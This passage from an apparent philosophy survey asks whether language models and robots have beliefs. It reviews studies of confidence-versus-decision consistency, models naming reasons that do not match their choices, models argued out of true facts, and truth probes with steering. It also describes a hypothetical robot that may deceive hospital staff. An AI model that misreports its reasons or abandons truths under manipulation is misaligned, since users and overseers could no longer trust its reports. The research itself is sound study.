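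Two further experiments produced milder inconsistencies. In one, models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. They tended to search more when they were less confident, but the relationship was only moderate, and it was practically zero for some combinations of model and confidence measure. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models sometimes dropped answers they were confident about and defended ones they were not confident about. Models whose confidence better matched their accuracy were hardly more likely to act consistently with that confidence. The average correlation between the two was 0.17 across the three experiments.

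*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure. The models' stated confidence helped predict whether they were right, but they mostly kept answering even when the penalty for a mistake was so high that abstaining would have been better.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for a subtler gap between what models say and what they decide. For example, a model might say that patients in two groups each have a 30% chance of heart disease but, in a separate conversation, diagnose the disease in only one group. If that group turns out to be ill more often, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probability leaves out, and a person who behaved this way would know more than they said.

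The researchers tested four language models on four medical tasks, with 200 cases in each. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. In all sixteen combinations of model and task, its decision contained information about the patient that its stated probability did not. For Llama 4 Scout, adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by an average of 15%. For DeepSeek R1 and the two versions of GPT-5, the average reduction was 5% or 6%.

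They also checked whether the models' decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in nine of the sixteen combinations, and in six more the data were compatible with no movement in the wrong direction. Only Llama, on a task about feverish children, clearly failed this test.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both checks exactly when its behaviour matches that of some roughly rational agent who really holds the stated probabilities as beliefs. Their only assumption about what the agent wants is that its preferences depend solely on what it does and on the patient's true condition. But the proof concerns only behaviour in the cases tested, so a sufficiently sophisticated liar could also pass by reporting false probabilities and making decisions that fit them.

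Smolin and Wilder's more favourable results come partly from newer models and partly from a more lenient test. Suppose a model rates an event as 60% likely but refuses a bet that wins two points if it happens and loses one if it doesn't. By a strict standard, its answers are inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder can still count it as coherent, like a person who dislikes gambling, if it reliably accepts such bets whenever its degree of belief is above, say, 75%.

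That seems right to me as a standard for people, but when applied to machines, it can lead us to excuse a regular gap between what a system says and what it does.

 The leniency matters mainly for the weaker models, because the strongest ones acted close to the thresholds in their instructions.

### Choices and the reasons given for them

A model can also choose consistently and give the wrong reason for its choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested for this with Schwitzgebel's view explicitly in mind. They gave models two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes (for drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability). Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model had to pick one option and name the attribute that mattered most.

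The researchers tested four families of models, each in two versions, one that reasoned at length and one that reasoned less or not at all. They estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute from its choices in 400 problems, then used these weights to predict its choices in 100 new problems. They also worked out which attribute contributed most to each predicted choice and compared it with the one the model named.

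| Theme | Weights predicted the model's choice | Named attribute matched the one with most influence |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 57.4% |
| Policy | 83.2% | 69.7% |
| Software | 80.0% | 55.9% |
| All three | 80.4% | 61.0% |

Some of the mismatches are unimportant, because two attributes may have had almost equal influence. In the cases where the most influential attribute had the largest lead over the others, the model named a different one only 11% of the time. When the researchers included an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, models almost never named it.

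But the remaining mismatches seem to be real. Freedman and Toni examined 314 cases in which the model had named one attribute but its past choices pointed to another. Removing the attribute its choices pointed to changed the decision in 59% of these cases, while removing the one it had named did so in 36%. Such a model's past choices are therefore a better guide to what it will choose next than its explanations are.

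Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have a weak form of "superficial belief", confined to this kind of decision. Schwitzgebel's view answers the objection that the weights show only what a model prefers, and that preferring safety to durability isn't a belief. He thinks that much the same dispositions make up wanting something more and believing that it matters more, as with Ethan and his truck. But those dispositions include what a person sincerely says about their priorities, so a model that chooses as though efficacy matters most but says that safety does would be, at best, an in-between case.

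### Beliefs under pressure

The final condition for belief\* is that the pattern should last unless someone presents new evidence. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried, without presenting new evidence, to talk sixteen models out of five claims that a model should be very reluctant to give up. The claims were that the Earth is round, the Moon landings happened, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. Eight of the models were available in October 2025, and the other eight were their successors from February 2026.

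The researchers used four kinds of pressure. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model trained on text can't really know anything, used its earlier concessions against it, and criticised the way it was arguing. They counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement, but not if it admitted uncertainty and still maintained the truth.

All eight older models gave in, typically within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship and trust were enough to persuade them. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rejected these appeals and pointed out the manipulation, but gave in later after arguments about knowledge. A model would first concede that it couldn't check its training data independently, then accept that this undermined its confidence in particular facts, and finally withdraw the claim it had been defending.

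People can usually lose an argument with a sceptic without changing their minds. Someone who can't prove that they aren't dreaming still believes that they have hands. Sokol and colleagues report that no model responded this way at the point where it gave in. They conclude that the models treated even arithmetic as something to defend with arguments, and held on to it only while they could answer the latest objection.

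The experiment shows that such failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers had five conversations with each model about each claim, and counted the model as failing on that claim if it failed in even one of them. They also combined cases in which a model endorsed a falsehood with cases in which it only suspended judgement. The October 2026 version of the paper states in one place that every conversation ran for twenty turns and in another that conversations stopped once the model gave in. The researchers didn't try the same script on people, some of whom might give in just to end the conversation.

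It is also unclear whether a model that says the Earth is flat has stopped believing\* that it is round. After giving in, GPT-4o described a whole flat-Earth picture, with a sun that circles overhead. The claim affected what the model said next, but an actor or a novelist could elaborate on a claim in the same way. A better test would be to ask the model, in the same conversation, to plan a real journey from Sydney to Santiago. If it still used distances that make sense only on a globe, its agreement that the Earth is flat would look more like politeness than a change of belief\*.

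Irrelevant information can also change a model's answers. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, asked sixteen open models whether simple statements, such as that Surat is in India, were true, false or neither. They then asked again after inserting 100 other statements into the prompt. Some were about invented things that could not have been in the models' training data, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. Others came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean.

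In the worst case, a model that had read about invented things stopped accepting 36.3% of the true statements it had accepted before. Statements from familiar fiction did much less damage. This makes it harder to explain the result by saying that the models were playing along with make-believe, because a familiar fictional place like Bikini Bottom should have encouraged that at least as much as an invented one like Norminsk. It would be strange for a person to stop believing that Surat is in India after reading a list of unfamiliar place names.

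Some of a model's beliefs may be more fragile than others held with equal confidence. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. To define a belief's stability, they consider the other claims the model doesn't reject, and take the proportion that leave its confidence in the belief above a threshold when it takes them as given. They estimated stability by using probes to read the models' internal activations, then checked whether it predicted the models' behaviour.

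The researchers paired beliefs that a model held with similar confidence but different stability, and challenged each one three times. The less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. But the effects were small, with a typical difference of one to three percentage points per challenge. The researchers could rule out a difference of zero or less with 95% confidence in only 11 of the 36 combinations. The measure also counts movement in either direction, so a model that became more confident under challenge would count as unstable.

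A model's probabilities can shift even in response to its own earlier answers. *From Drift to Coherence*, a 2026 conference paper, tests this by having a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Since the model receives no new information, its probabilities should not drift predictably. The paper reports that they do drift at first, then settle into a coherent distribution after enough repetitions. A test of what a model believes\* may therefore give a different result on the first answer than on the twentieth.

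### Which thing holds the belief

If a model outputs "the Earth is flat" in one conversation and "the Earth is round" in a thousand others, we have to decide what the believer is before we can say what it believes. The believer might be the trained model, which is the same in every conversation, or the model as it runs in a single conversation, often called an instance. If instances are the believers, one may have lost a belief that the others still have.

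Smolin and Wilder tested how much this choice matters. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 thirty cases from each domain and had each model reason about every case five separate times without giving a probability. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times, each time from the same point, and asked for a probability. If only the trained model mattered, answers that followed the same reasoning should have been no more alike than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case.

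Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning were much more alike. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. In a further test with all sixteen prompts, an instance's answers were usually easier to predict from its own other answers than from those of an instance that had reasoned differently about the same case. But the other instance's answers still helped, which suggests that instances of the same model share a good deal.

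This fits how we would naturally talk about two nursing robots that run the same model, only one of which saw someone move the pills. Both may believe\* that penicillin is an antibiotic, because of their shared training, but only one believes\* that the pills are in the new drawer. We can attribute the general knowledge to the model and the belief\* about the pills to the robot that saw them moved without contradiction.

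Another candidate is a persona, a character that a model adopts. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider which of the things associated with a language model, if any, we should identify as minds. They argue for the instance on the grounds that the model's attention mechanism, which lets it draw on earlier text, sustains something like psychological connections over a conversation. But they also see promise in identifying the mind with a persona, either one within a particular instance or one that belongs to the model more generally.

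Personas matter most when a model seems to contradict itself. If it asserts a claim when playing a cautious doctor and denies it when playing a quack, we could say that one believer is incoherent, or that two believers disagree. Wilder raises the same question, and adds the possibility that an agent underneath the personas has beliefs of its own. We shouldn't settle this by picking whichever answer makes the model look most consistent, because if every contradiction creates a new believer, no model can fail a test of consistency.

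A superficialist can avoid this by asking how far each pattern extends. If the doctor persona gives the same answers across many conversations, and draws the same conclusions from them, attributing beliefs\* to the persona is useful. If its opinions last for only two or three replies, little is stable enough to call a belief\*, whatever we count as the believer.

### From text to robots

All these experiments tested language models through text. The models recommended screening patients but didn't examine anyone, and they bet imaginary money. No model controlled a robot's body, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about whether a robot's movements would fit its words.

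Whether a model that only produces text could believe anything depends on the version of superficialism. Schwitzgebel points out that if belief requires dispositions to act bodily in the world we share, such a model could never believe anything, while a robot might. On a version that requires only the right verbal dispositions, a chatbot could already qualify, and a robot's movements would be further evidence of belief.

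Smolin and Wilder's method would adapt naturally to the nursing robot. Researchers could ask it where the pills are, ask how sure it is, tell it to fetch them, and have a colleague ask it for directions. They could also offer it a choice between going straight to the drawer and first making a slower check of the whole room. If one degree of belief predicted what it said, where it went and when it checked, that would be evidence of a pattern covering both speech and movement. Researchers could then move the pills, both in the robot's sight and out of it, to see whether the whole pattern changed when it should.

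Beliefs\* would also be harder to test in a robot than in these text experiments. In the kidney test, the researchers knew exactly what information the model had because they had written it into the prompt. A robot that goes to the wrong drawer might have an outdated belief\*, a dirty camera or a faulty wheel. Schwitzgebel accepts paralysis as an excuse for not acting on a belief, and a jammed wheel seems to be a similar excuse. Researchers would therefore have to check the robot's sensors and motors before counting a wrong turn as evidence about what it believes\*.

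## Evidence from internal structure

When engineers check a robot's camera and wheels before judging what it believes, they look inside it only to make sense of its behaviour. A representationalist would look inside it for the belief itself, such as a stored representation that the pills are in the drawer.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use findings from psychology to defend representationalism about people. They argue that stored representations, built from parts like sentences, explain how people's beliefs form, combine and change. They think a list of dispositions only describes what needs explaining.

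### The psychological evidence

In a card-sorting experiment that Jerome Bruner and his colleagues reported in 1956, some people had to make a pile of the spades and clubs, and others a pile of the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. These are the same cards, but people with the negative instruction were much slower and made more mistakes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this is because the two groups represented the task differently, and those with the negative instruction had to work out that a spade was neither a diamond nor a heart before they could place it. If a belief about the task were only a disposition to put certain cards in a pile, both groups would have had the same disposition, and there would be no reason for one to do worse.

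In a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, participants spent some time turning knobs, a very dull task, and then agreed to tell other people that it was fun. Some were paid $20 to tell this lie and others only $1. Those paid $1 later gave the task higher ratings. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. On this account, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but people who had lied for $1 found this hard to reconcile with their belief that they were good people, so they came to believe that the task really had been fun.

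Much of this seems to happen unconsciously. When people choose between two things they ranked about equally, they tend to rank the chosen one higher afterwards, and the effect is larger in people whose amnesia prevents them from remembering their first ranking. Time can also strengthen a belief. In the "sleeper effect", someone rejects a claim because it comes from an unreliable source, but later finds it more credible as they stop associating it with the source. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask why an unexercised disposition would grow stronger like this.

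Other findings concern the structure of thought. People who have just read "doctor" recognise "nurse" as a word faster than they recognise "tree", which suggests that the mind stores concepts in a network where activating one activates its neighbours. In a 2012 study, participants read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and then a 3 appeared too briefly for them to notice. They responded faster to an 8 afterwards, but an unnoticed 8 did not speed up their responses to a 3. If they had merely associated the two numbers, the effect should have worked in both directions. The one-way effect matches the logic of the sentence, so Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the mind automatically applies a rule of inference to representations because of their form.

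### How much a superficialist can accept

Superficialists can accept all of these results, and some pose little threat to their view. Psychologists measured dissonance by how people rated a task, so we can describe their finding as a change in people's dispositions. Someone who lies for a dollar becomes more inclined to praise the task and perhaps to remember it fondly. The finding is awkward for Posłajko, who thinks that the category of belief supports few surprising generalisations, but less so for Schwitzgebel, who has no reason to deny that patterns of disposition change in surprising ways.

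He can deal with the card-sorters similarly. His account of belief covers feelings and inferences as well as the final pile of cards, and people who silently repeat "not a diamond, not a heart" differ in their feelings and inferences from people looking for spades and clubs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would ask what causes those differences. Representations may well cause them, but a superficialist can say that the representations cause the pattern without being the belief.

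Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't think this position is stable. Just as a fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, a disposition needs an event to trigger it, such as the activation of a representation. The dispositionalist could reply that whatever underlies the disposition does the causing. If that is a brain state, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum see no hope of finding one kind that all believers in a proposition share. If it is a psychological state, it is presumably a representation, as the representationalist claims. The dispositionalist could instead deny that beliefs cause anything, but Schwitzgebel accepts that people draw conclusions from their beliefs, and inference is a causal process.

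This argument assumes that if representations explain what beliefs do, beliefs must *be* representations. Yet Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a personality trait, Barack Obama's conscientiousness, can help us understand why he has no credit card debt, although it is not part of the mechanism that produces his behaviour. Schwitzgebel can say the same about belief, since he models it on traits. But the experiment with the 3 and the 8 suggests that beliefs, unlike traits, combine to produce new beliefs according to what they are about. To keep the comparison, Schwitzgebel has to treat this combining as one more part of the pattern and leave its explanation to cognitive science.

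These experiments were also all on people, so Schwitzgebel can repeat that facts about people don't settle what to say about robots or aliens. This reply is especially strong against Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum because they are psychofunctionalists, who think cognitive science discovers the laws that distinguish belief from other attitudes. Two of their laws are that people acquire beliefs automatically and that people feel discomfort when they meet contrary evidence. An alien that weighed evidence calmly and changed its mind without discomfort would break the second law, but it would be odd to conclude that it had no beliefs. The laws are more plausible as an account of how belief works in people.

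Schwitzgebel doesn't rely on this reply consistently. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, he imagines scientists finding the structure that a person has if they believe their daughter is at school, and writes, "That day, I abandon dispositionalism." But if facts about people can't settle what belief is in general, that discovery shouldn't make him abandon dispositionalism, at least for robots.

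### Counting beliefs

Schwitzgebel also argues that talk of stored beliefs creates puzzles that don't need solving. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he objects that representationalism commits us to too much about the mind's architecture and treats a cartoon sketch of it as a theory. One problem he raises is tacit beliefs, which a person has without ever having thought about them. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine and fewer than 127, and may even believe that Shakespeare probably thought there were fewer planets than there are. A representationalist has to say which of these beliefs the person has stored. For a dispositionalist, the person is ready to act and reason as though there were eight planets, and we can describe that readiness with whichever sentence is most convenient.

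Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that this is a question for experiments. All else being equal, retrieving a stored representation takes less time than working something out, so people who have stored only "there are eight planets" should take longer to agree that there are fewer than 127 planets than that there are eight. They admit that reaction times alone can't settle this, since remembering an old password may take longer than judging whether the universe contains more atoms than there have been presidents named Bush.

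This is a good answer to the charge that the question is meaningless. But on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view, a person literally believes only what they have stored. In ordinary English, an astronomer believes that there are fewer than 127 planets even if the thought has never occurred to her. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that their theory "makes a hash of our intuitions" about who believes what, and they trust the science over the intuitions. That may be the right policy for psychologists. But whether people will be speaking correctly when they say that a robot believes something depends on what the ordinary word means, and a theory that departs from ordinary usage is a less reliable guide to that.

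Some representationalists also argue that people can store contradictory beliefs in separate "fragments". The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that it was parallel to the railway, and that the railway ran east to west. He hadn't noticed the conflict because he didn't use all three beliefs at once. Schwitzgebel describes a mother who insists that her son doesn't smoke marijuana but feels dread when he comes home with red eyes, and who harshly criticises a friend whose child smokes it. On the representationalist account, she has stored both "he smokes" and "he doesn't", and she criticises the friend to relieve the dissonance. This explains the details of the story better than calling her an in-between case does. However, Schwitzgebel invented the mother, so her behaviour isn't evidence for either theory.

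### Beliefs written in English

Unlike a person's beliefs, some machines' beliefs can be read directly, because they are stored in text files. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses language agents, programs that combine a language model with written records of the agent's observations, goals and plans. Its main example is a group of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues placed in Smallville, a simulated town, in 2023.

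The program writes down what each agent observes as English sentences in a "memory stream". Because the stream soon becomes long, the language model scores the memories for importance and selects those relevant to the agent's situation. It then draws general conclusions from them, writes a plan for the day and revises the plan if something unexpected happens. The conclusions and the plan go into the stream too, where they can affect what the agent does next.

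Fodor, the representationalist who proposed the language of thought, held that a theory treats something as having beliefs and desires if it posits states that meet three conditions. The states must have content that can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. They must have causal powers. And they must largely fit the generalisations of common-sense psychology, such as that people do what they think will get them what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the sentences in an agent's memory stream meet all three conditions, with English as the agent's language of thought. The sentences are true or false, they affect what the agent does, and we can predict what it will do by reasoning from them.

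A nursing robot built like this might have the line "The pills are in the second drawer on the left" in its memory. A representationalist could hardly deny that this is a stored representation with the right content. But a notice on the ward wall has the same content and can send a nurse to the drawer, and it is nobody's belief. The third condition is therefore the important one. If the robot retrieves the line whenever it is relevant, combines it with other lines, and deletes it after seeing someone move the pills, the line works much as a belief does. If the language model often fails to use the line or misinterprets it, the line is less like a belief and more like a note that someone forgot to check.

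The memory file also contains very little of what the robot needs to know. It may record where the pills are, but probably not that people swallow pills or that drawers open. The robot gets that information from the language model, which doesn't store it as English sentences.

Some representationalists will not be satisfied even if the file works well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that psychofunctionalists may refuse to credit language agents with beliefs, because the agents' inner workings differ so much from ours. By Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's laws, the robot would need something like discomfort when it found the drawer empty. Moore and Botterill are less demanding about format. They think people store beliefs in diverse formats, so the robot's information about pills in general could count as a belief even if it is nothing like a sentence.

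### Representations inside language models

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations in the language model itself. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet all five.

The main case study is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The model never saw the board or the rules, but it learned to produce legal moves. The researchers then trained a separate program to work out, from the model's internal activity alone, whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The program was wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the model's internal states carry information about the board, which is what informational theories require.

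Carrying information isn't enough if the model doesn't use it. The researchers therefore altered the internal activity to encode a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach. The result is good evidence for causal efficacy, another of the conditions, and is hard to explain by saying the model had memorised games.

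Structural theories require the relations among representations to mirror relations among the things represented, as they do on a map. GPT-3, which had only processed text, could learn from a few examples which numerical codes stood for shades of red and then work out which stood for shades of blue, so it apparently had some grasp of how the colours are related. Other theories require a history of selection. A toad has perceptual states that detect small, dark, moving objects because toads with such states caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein think training is a similar kind of selection, because it keeps the internal settings that improve a language model's predictions.

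The evidence is more mixed on the remaining condition, that a system should reason with its representations roughly as people do. Researchers who traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku found it combining separately stored facts to answer a question, and choosing a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. But other researchers found that Othello-GPT seems to pick its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. Some models that have learned that A is B can't produce the statement that B is A. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the model does have representations, but they are very complicated and depend heavily on context.

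They conclude that language models have robust representations, but leave it open whether they have beliefs. Nearly every theory of belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they regard the instability of what models say as potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. So even by representationalist standards, the case for representation is stronger than the case for belief. A representation of the board shows that the model keeps track of the game, but a model could also represent a board that it was only imagining, so finding a belief would require finding whatever marks a claim as true.

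### How a probe works

Researchers use probes to look for such a marker. *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs* explains the appeal of reading a model's beliefs directly: models often state falsehoods with great conviction, and a reading might show when a model "knows" better. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare a probe to a brain scan that reveals whether someone believes the claim they are thinking about.

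1. Researchers collect sentences that are uncontroversially true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and label them.
2. They run each sentence through the language model, which turns every word into a long list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of layers.
3. At a chosen layer, they copy the list for the last word. By that point, the list also contains information about the words before it.
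4. They train a small classifier to predict the label, "true" or "false", from this list. The classifier never sees the sentence.
5. They test the classifier on sentences that it hasn't come across before.

The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

Pr(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of numbers from the model, and w and b are what the probe learns in training. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two, and the probe had learned w = (2, −1) and b = 0. If the sentence about Paris produces x = (1.5, 0.5), the total is 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the probability is about 0.92. If the sentence about penguins produces (−1, 0.8), the total is −2.8 and the probability is about 0.06. The weights define a direction in the space of possible lists, and the probe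 assigns a higher probability of truth to sentences whose lists lie further along it.

Researchers can also use the same weights to intervene on the model, which they call steering. Subtracting (2, −1) from the numbers for the Paris sentence gives (−0.5, 1.5), for which the probe gives 0.08. The researchers can put the altered numbers back into the model, let it continue, and see whether it now behaves as though Paris were not the capital of France.

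### What would make it a belief

A probe that predicts whether statements are true may be detecting something other than belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling what it detects belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

The representation should be accurate about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs. A state that got half of the world's capitals wrong would fail this requirement, because it couldn't help explain why the model answers questions about capitals so well. But accuracy is not enough, because researchers can only train a probe on settled claims. The true claims among these also tend to be easy to check online and believed by most Westerners, so the probe might have learned to detect either of those properties instead of truth.

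The representation should also be coherent. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should mark "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way. Some well-known probes from 2023 were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but their accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with "not" in them.

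Uniformity requires the same method of reading the representation to work across different subjects. A probe that worked for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities would fail this condition. One study found that the direction representing truth could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein include the condition partly because nobody could use a probe to discover what a model believes about a new subject if each subject needed its own probe.

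Finally, the model must use the representation as a belief. Suppose someone wants to stay dry in the rain and asks the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should become less likely to recommend the umbrella. If its advice stays the same whatever they do to the representation, it isn't using the representation as a belief. A probe of Othello-GPT could fail this test if it computed the board from a record of past moves in the model's activity, when the model had never computed the board itself.

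*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) provides unusually direct evidence that a model's internal states affect whether it retracts an answer it has just given. Models tended to keep answers that their internal states marked as correct and to retract those marked as incorrect, even when the marking was wrong. Steering the state towards "correct" made retractions rarer, and steering it towards "incorrect" made them much more common. A state that predicts behaviour even when it misrepresents the facts is a better candidate for belief than one that only tracks the truth, because people act on their false beliefs too.

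Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested for all four conditions. They applied simple probes of the kind described above to the residual stream, which is the running list of numbers that each layer of a language model adds to, and to individual attention heads, which are small components that move information from one word to another. They found that large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and that steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. Training probes on varied data yielded directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard take the results overall to support the view that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts.

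This is a considerable advance on the earlier probes, but the coherence is only moderate, and coherence is an important condition. It would be hard to credit a person with a firm belief either way if they accepted a claim but often failed to reject its denial. The conditions also omit the stability that Schwitzgebel requires of a belief\*, because Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave stability over time for later work. A model could therefore meet all their conditions for believing that the Earth is round at the start of a conversation and agree that it is flat by the end.

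### Whether internals can be read without behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models partly because they think there is too little behavioural evidence. Economists can find out what a person thinks is likely by offering them bets, but a language model can't spend its winnings and may not care about them. Researchers do, however, have complete access to a model's internal numbers. The claim that there is too little behavioural evidence has become weaker since 2024, now that Smolin and Wilder have predicted models' decisions from a single degree of belief.

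Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that complete access to a model's internals doesn't help much unless we already know a lot about what the model does. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. A nurse may treat every blood sample as infectious without believing that they all are. Her acceptance guides her actions, applies to many kinds of patient and fits with the other things she accepts. A similar state in a model could meet all or most of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

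We have to vary the situation to tell belief from acceptance. Belief should change with the evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change, while acceptance depends on the stakes. If a nurse would bet her own money that a sample was clean but still wears gloves to handle it, she accepts that it is infectious without believing it. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too coarse to detect this difference, and that designing the data to train a better probe would be a research project in itself.

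They also point out that the concepts researchers bring to a probe affect the results. The results for Othello-GPT were very different depending on whether researchers labeled the squares by color, as black or white, or by player, as belonging to the one whose turn it was or to the opponent. More recent work suggests that models track truth along two directions, one general and one that depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negative. It isn't obvious that either corresponds to what we would call taking something to be true.

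Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects in the dark through distortions in an electric field. Scientists studied how the fish respond to signals applied across the whole body. They had to watch the fish hunt to learn that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow, local ones. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

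This is a convincing argument against studying internals alone, but it doesn't show that behaviour would suffice. The scientists had to observe the hunting to know what to look for, and then they found the mechanism by looking inside the fish. Researchers could study acceptance in the same way, by raising the stakes for a model without giving it new evidence and checking whether its choices changed while the probe's reading stayed the same. If so, the probe would help show that the model had changed what it accepted and not what it believed, which its choices alone might leave unclear.

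Chalmers's proposed "thought logging", which would list an AI system's attitudes, faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. Logging "believes that the sample is infectious" rather than "accepts" or "imagines" would require a rule that connects each attitude with a pattern of internal activity. Researchers would presumably have to develop it by comparing internal activity with behaviour in many situations. Once the rule was reliable, though, they could apply it in situations where the machine hadn't yet acted.

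### When behaviour and internals disagree

Suppose a nursing robot tells everyone that the pills are in the second drawer and goes there at pill time, but a probe that has been reliable on other subjects indicates that the robot represents this claim as false. The probe may be wrong, the robot may be deceiving the staff, or it may accept the hospital's official inventory, which lists the second drawer, without believing it.

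The engineers could steer the representation towards "true" and watch what changed. If nothing changed in any situation they tried, they would have good reason to think that the robot doesn't use the representation as a belief, and representationalists, like superficialists, should then disregard the probe's reading. But they might find that the robot had been checking the third drawer whenever the ward was empty, and stopped after they changed the representation. Then the probe would have revealed a disposition that nobody had noticed. Superficialists and representationalists could agree that the robot hadn't believed what it said, but they would disagree about whether these checks were part of its real belief or only a sign of it.

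A different robot might do and say everything right, even though its engineers find no representation of where the pills are, only thousands of narrow rules like those in Othello-GPT. Herrmann and Levinstein would see little point in crediting it with a belief. Schwitzgebel could still say that it believes\* the pills are in the drawer. But he too should want to know about the rules, because narrow rules are more likely to leave gaps, and the robot might fail as soon as the hospital rearranged the ward. Even if the rules somehow covered every possible situation, the two sides would still disagree about whether the robot had a belief.

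## Choice experiments and the question of desire

The nursing robot goes to the drawer at pill time because its job is to get pills to patients. Schwitzgebel's robot examples are about what the robot believes, and he takes its goal for granted. But to infer either a robot's beliefs or its desires from its behaviour, we need to know something about the other.

Robert Stalnaker explains belief and desire in terms of each other, in definitions that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote from his 1984 book. To desire something is to be disposed to do whatever would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to do whatever would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. An observer therefore has to work out a person's beliefs and desires together.

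Suppose the robot goes to the second drawer. It may want the pills and believe they are there, or it may want bandages and believe the bandages are there. To find out, a nurse could put pills and bandages on a table in front of it. The robot can see where both are, so its choice shows which it wants. If it takes the pills, its trip to the drawer is evidence that it believed the pills were inside. This assumes that the robot recognises both objects and that its goal hasn't changed since the trip, so in practice researchers need many choices.

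The same problem arises in medical decisions. As in Smolin and Wilder's screening prompts, the right choice depends on both the probability of disease and how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. If a doctor thinks the probability is 20%, a diagnosis makes sense only if missing a case is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. At 60%, it makes sense even if missing a case is slightly less bad. We therefore can't infer the doctor's priorities from the diagnosis alone.

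Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, dealt with this by asking four language models for their probabilities and their decisions separately. They then worked out which costs would best explain the decisions, including a cost for declining to decide. Depending on the model, these inferred costs accounted for 61% to 82% of its decisions. The costs that the models stated when asked accounted for only 24% to 58%. The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the decisions, but a model's description of its priorities was still a poor guide to what it would do.

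### What a desire requires

Stalnaker's definition of desire requires only dispositions to act. Other philosophers, such as T. M. Scanlon and Neil Sinhababu, hold that desire also influences attention, so that a thirsty person tends to notice cafés. On the hedonic theory, to desire that something be the case is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. A machine without experience would have no desires on this theory, however hard it worked towards a goal.

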